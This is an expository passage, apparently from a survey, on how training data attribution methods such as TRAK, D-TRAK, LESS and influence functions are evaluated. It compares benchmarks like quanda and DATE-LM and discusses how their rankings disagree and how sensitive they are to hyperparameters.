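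Deng and colleagues compared attribution methods in *dattri*, using LOO correlation, the LDS and the search for mislabelled examples. The best method depended on the kind of model. Influence functions did well on linear models, and TRAK did best in most other settings.

The three tests disagreed little on neural networks, partly because they often failed to separate the methods. On the three-layer MNIST network, for example, every method failed the LOO test, so it gave no ranking to compare with the LDS ranking.

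Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, assembled a wider set of tests. They fine-tuned two ResNet-18 classifiers on altered versions of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, and compared representer points, an influence function, TracIn, TRAK and random scores. Besides the subclass test and a search for mislabelled images, they used three tests that the earlier sections have not covered:

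- **Shortcut detection.** They added a yellow box to 20% of the training images of pomegranates. When the box makes the classifier call some other image a pomegranate, the training images with boxes should rank highest.
- **Mixed datasets.** They added 200 sketches of pandas labelled "basketball". When the classifier calls a new panda sketch a basketball, those 200 sketches should rank highest.
- **Top-k cardinality.** They counted how many different training images appear in the top k across all test images, and divided by the largest number possible. A method that gives every prediction the same explanation scores close to zero.

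Some of these tests are bound to disagree. A method that ranks 100,000 training images at random for each of 1,000 test images will fill the 10,000 top-ten places with about 9,500 different images, so its top-10 cardinality is 0.95, which is nearly perfect. A method that passes the mixed-datasets test perfectly on 100 panda sketches fills all 1,000 places from the same 200 training images, so its cardinality on those sketches is at most 0.20. Averaging a method's results over such tests would therefore sometimes raise its score for wrong attributions.

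Bareeva and colleagues also warn that they did not use the best available versions of the methods. They computed TRAK from only one model, and restricted the influence function and TracIn to the last layer to save computation. A low score in their comparison may reflect these choices.

Tests with the same name can differ too. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) searched for mislabelled examples by adding up the absolute values of each training example's scores over all the test examples, instead of by self-influence. Grad-Cos can't beat chance with self-influence, but it might with these totals. Two papers could therefore correctly report opposite results for Grad-Cos on "mislabelled examples".

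By July 2026, quanda offered eleven tests and ready-made models for running them, including a BERT classifier and a GPT-2 model for fact tracing. Sharing these tests and models removes some of the differences between experiments. But quanda does not include LOO retraining or the removal of top-ranked examples, so the LDS is its only test that retrains models on less data.

### DATE-LM

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods for language models on three practical tasks, along with simple alternatives that are not attribution methods.

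In the first task, each method chose training data. For pretraining, a one-billion-parameter model trained for another 200 steps on the chosen text. For fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on instructions chosen to help with one of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics and difficult reasoning.

The second task was to find the unsafe examples, of which there were fewer than 100, among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data also included refusals to toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style but contain safe answers.

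The third task was to find the training examples that taught a model a fact. To make keyword search less effective, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting text with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft.

The table gives results for the eight-billion-weight Llama models. The first column is the average accuracy on the three fine-tuning benchmarks. The next two columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a ranking puts unsafe examples nearer the top. A random ranking would score about 0.01. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text.

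| Method | Fine-tuning accuracy | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals | Facts, recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 61.8% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 60.7% | – | – | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 62.1% | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| WildGuard | – | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |
| Grad-Dot | – | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| Grad-Cos | 60.6% | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 61.2% | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |

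No method led on all three tasks. Representation similarity came closest on these models, although Jiao and colleagues count it as a baseline. Grad-Cos and LESS, the two gradient methods tested on fine-tuning, selected data that worked slightly worse on average than randomly selected data.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the model. On Pythia-1B, a smaller model, LESS did better than representation similarity at finding both unsafe examples and facts. The ranking also depended on the measure used within a single task. On the eight-billion-weight model, LESS had the highest mean reciprocal rank for facts, at 0.991, because it nearly always ranked a supporting example first, but it found fewer of the supporting examples than Grad-Cos.

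Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beat the baselines at tracing facts. The results for the largest model support this only weakly, since representation similarity practically tied with Grad-Cos, and Grad-Dot did worse than BM25.

Refusals lowered the performance of every attribution method far more than that of WildGuard. Training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely, so ranking refusals among the causes of unsafe answers looks like an error. The test alone can't determine whether it is, because it checks each example's type, not its effect on the model. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the model without the 30 examples that LESS flagged most strongly, and it became safer.

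### A method without a justification

In the experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the same method performed best on two tests, although theory gave no reason to expect it to.

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, it receives an image with added noise and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. TRAK computes its scores from the gradient of this loss, which seems the obvious choice for explaining the loss itself.

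Zheng and colleagues tried other functions in its place. One was the squared size of the predicted noise, which does not depend on whether the prediction is right. They call the resulting method D-TRAK. The table gives the LDS for a model trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, with the ordinary training loss always the output to be predicted.

| Function used to compute the gradients | LDS, test images | LDS, generated images |
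|---|---|---|
| Training loss (TRAK) | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Variational bound, the objective from which the training loss derives | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Squared size of the predicted noise (D-TRAK) | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average of the predicted noise | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Largest entry of the predicted noise | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Zheng and colleagues then kept D-TRAK's function the same and tested it on other data. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, it scored 0.21 on test images, compared with 0.14 for TRAK and less than 0.01 for Grad-Dot. The cosine similarity of the raw pixels scored 0.03, higher than Grad-Dot. D-TRAK also did better in a removal test, in which they measured how much the generated image changed.

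They have no satisfactory explanation, but one of their experiments offers a clue. They mixed the functions so that the gradient became

2 · [λ · predicted noise − (1 − λ) · actual noise] · J

where J describes how the predicted noise changes with the model's weights, and λ is the proportion of the mix. At λ = 1 this is D-TRAK's gradient. At λ = ½ it is half of TRAK's, which makes no difference to the ranking. TRAK had the lowest LDS of any mixture, and the score rose towards both ends.

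Suppose the actual noise at two pixels is (0.9, −0.6) and the model predicts (1.0, −0.5). TRAK uses the difference, (0.1, 0.1), which is small and points in quite a different direction from both the actual and the predicted noise. Zheng and colleagues suggest that D-TRAK's function better preserves the information in J. The usual loss caused a similar problem for well-learned tokens in language models.

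D-TRAK's lead is evidence mostly against the theory, or at least against applying it here, rather than against the tests. Training noise lowers every method's LDS by the same factor, so it can't explain the lead. The lead also appeared on data that Zheng and colleagues had not used to choose the function, and in a removal test that checks a different part of the ranking. TRAK's derivation treats the network as a linear model, and when that approximation is poor, the gradient it leads to may not be the best choice.

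Both tests, though, measure only whether a method ranks the training images usefully. D-TRAK computes its scores from a function other than the loss, so even a perfect ranking would not make those scores estimates of how much the loss would change.

A plausibility test might have ranked a different method first. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), a later comparison on diffusion models, shows the top-ranked training images for one generated picture of a car. Most methods returned mainly cars, including methods that only compare how images look. D-TRAK's list also contained boats, aircraft and a dog. Although this is only one picture, it shows how a method that predicts retraining comparatively well can produce explanations that a user would reject.

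### Where the tests do agree

quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* sorts tests into comparisons with retraining, practical tasks, and checks for desirable properties. The LDS and the removal test both belong with retraining, and they have usually favoured similar methods, as they did for D-TRAK.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares tests without training noise on a related problem, context attribution, which scores the pieces of text in a language model's prompt. An experimenter can delete a piece and run the same model again without retraining it. The removal test and the LDS ranked the methods in much the same order, but a third measure, which also covers how consistent the attributions are when the model's prior knowledge varies, ranked them differently.

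Even the first two tests sometimes disagreed. On questions from Natural Questions, with an eight-billion-weight Llama model, ContextCite and TracLLM both scored 54.02 after five deletions, but their LDS values were 0.89 and 0.62. After one deletion, ContextCite was well ahead, at 34.07 to 14.31. The paper also warns that both tests favour methods based on leaving pieces out, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

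Another approach is to compare methods with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) measures the rank correlation between two methods' scores and how much their top-ranked documents overlap. It also trains a small classifier to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method ranks higher. The classifier can reveal a relationship between the methods even when their correlation is low. Two keyword searches would also agree with each other, so agreement between methods doesn't show that either is correct.

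### Tuning a method on the test

Most attribution methods have settings to choose, such as the damping, the size of the random projection and the checkpoint. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that, for most methods, a small change in some setting could change the LDS a lot, and the best value of one setting depended on the value of another.

For example, earlier experiments had found that TRAK's LDS fell as the projection size grew, even though compressing gradients less should preserve more information. The 2025 experiments traced this to too little damping. With gradients compressed to 8,192 numbers, TRAK did poorly when the damping was low, but once the damping was tuned, it did better than with smaller projections.

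This happens because a larger projection brings the matrix that TRAK inverts closer to having no inverse. The gradients hardly vary in some directions, so the matrix has very small entries for them. If the entry is 0.001 for one direction and 1 for another, the inverse multiplies a gradient's component in the first direction by 1,000 and in the second by 1. The scores then depend almost entirely on the first direction, which contains little information. Adding damping of 0.1 to both entries reduces the multipliers to about 9.9 and 0.9.

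An experimenter who compares a new method with TRAK at a large projection and low damping could therefore report a win that would disappear after tuning, even though both results would be accurate. Stopping training at a different epoch also changed the LDS significantly, so the choice of checkpoint can determine which method wins. Zheng and colleagues list insensitivity to the checkpoint as one of D-TRAK's practical advantages.

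Tuning only one method is unfair, but tuning all of them on the final test inflates their scores. If 20 settings are equally good but noise makes their measured LDS vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.04 better than it is. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the settings on one group of retrained models and test examples and reporting the LDS on another.

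Tuning can matter a lot when the differences between methods are small, as they are in DATE-LM's pretraining results. DATE-LM added random noise to every method's scores to make the selected text more varied, and tried up to four amounts of noise. With too much or too little, attribution methods could do worse than random selection. The main results use the best amount for each method. Starting from the later checkpoint, accuracy was 49.8% for random selection and between 50.1% and 50.6% for the selection methods. Some of that gain may come from keeping the best of several results for each method, which was not done for random selection because it had no noise level to tune.

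People use attribution to avoid retraining, so they usually have no retrained models to help them choose the damping. They will get the published accuracy only if the published settings also suit their model.

### Judging attribution by the decisions it improves

If the tests disagree, one response is to judge methods by the use that matters most. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues make this case in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), arguing that attribution should be evaluated by how useful it is for deciding what to train language models on.

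Matlin and colleagues want developers to look for a property that explains why certain documents helped, turn it into a rule for choosing data, and test the rule on new text. They do not mean that developers should simply add more of the highest-scoring text. Text that helped a model learn something may be redundant afterwards, and text that had no effect early on may become useful later. A ranking also applies only to the run that produced it.

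The rule must then beat less compute-intensive ways of choosing data, such as a classifier or the model's perplexity, when the total compute is the same for both, including the compute used for attribution. Matlin and colleagues say their position fails if such rules do not win under this condition.

Current evidence suggests that it will be hard for attribution methods to beat simpler ways of selecting training data. From DATE-LM's later pretraining checkpoint, Grad-Cos and BM25 both reached 50.26%, but Grad-Cos took 11 times as much compute. A classifier that rates how educational a text is reached 50.63% with 1.07 times the compute of random selection. Jiao and colleagues point out that methods which adapt to the model may gain more over a long training run than their 200-step runs could show.

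Matlin and colleagues' main example is the work of Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic output from a small language model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and a few unusual tokens. After separating these, Coalson and colleagues suppressed learning of the toxic passages during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this beats a low-compute classifier of toxic tokens once the compute used for attribution is included.

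This is a sensible standard for a developer with a compute budget, and it is harder to pass by accident than a search for randomly flipped labels. But it is a poor replacement for a causal test. The classifier of educational text would be the best attribution method in that experiment if usefulness were the measure of correctness, yet it improved the model without any information about which documents had caused the model's existing behaviour.

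A correct attribution can also be useless for deciding what data to add next. Suppose a model learned long division entirely from one textbook. Retraining without the book would remove the skill, so the book should get a high score, but adding ten similar books might not improve the skill further.

Matlin and colleagues distinguish between asking which data contributed to a behaviour and asking whether changing the data helps. They state that a successful change does not prove that the explanation behind it was right. Some uses of attribution depend only on the first question. For instance, Zheng and colleagues want to compensate artists whose work shaped a generated image, and what an artist is owed does not depend on whether more of the same pictures would improve the next model.
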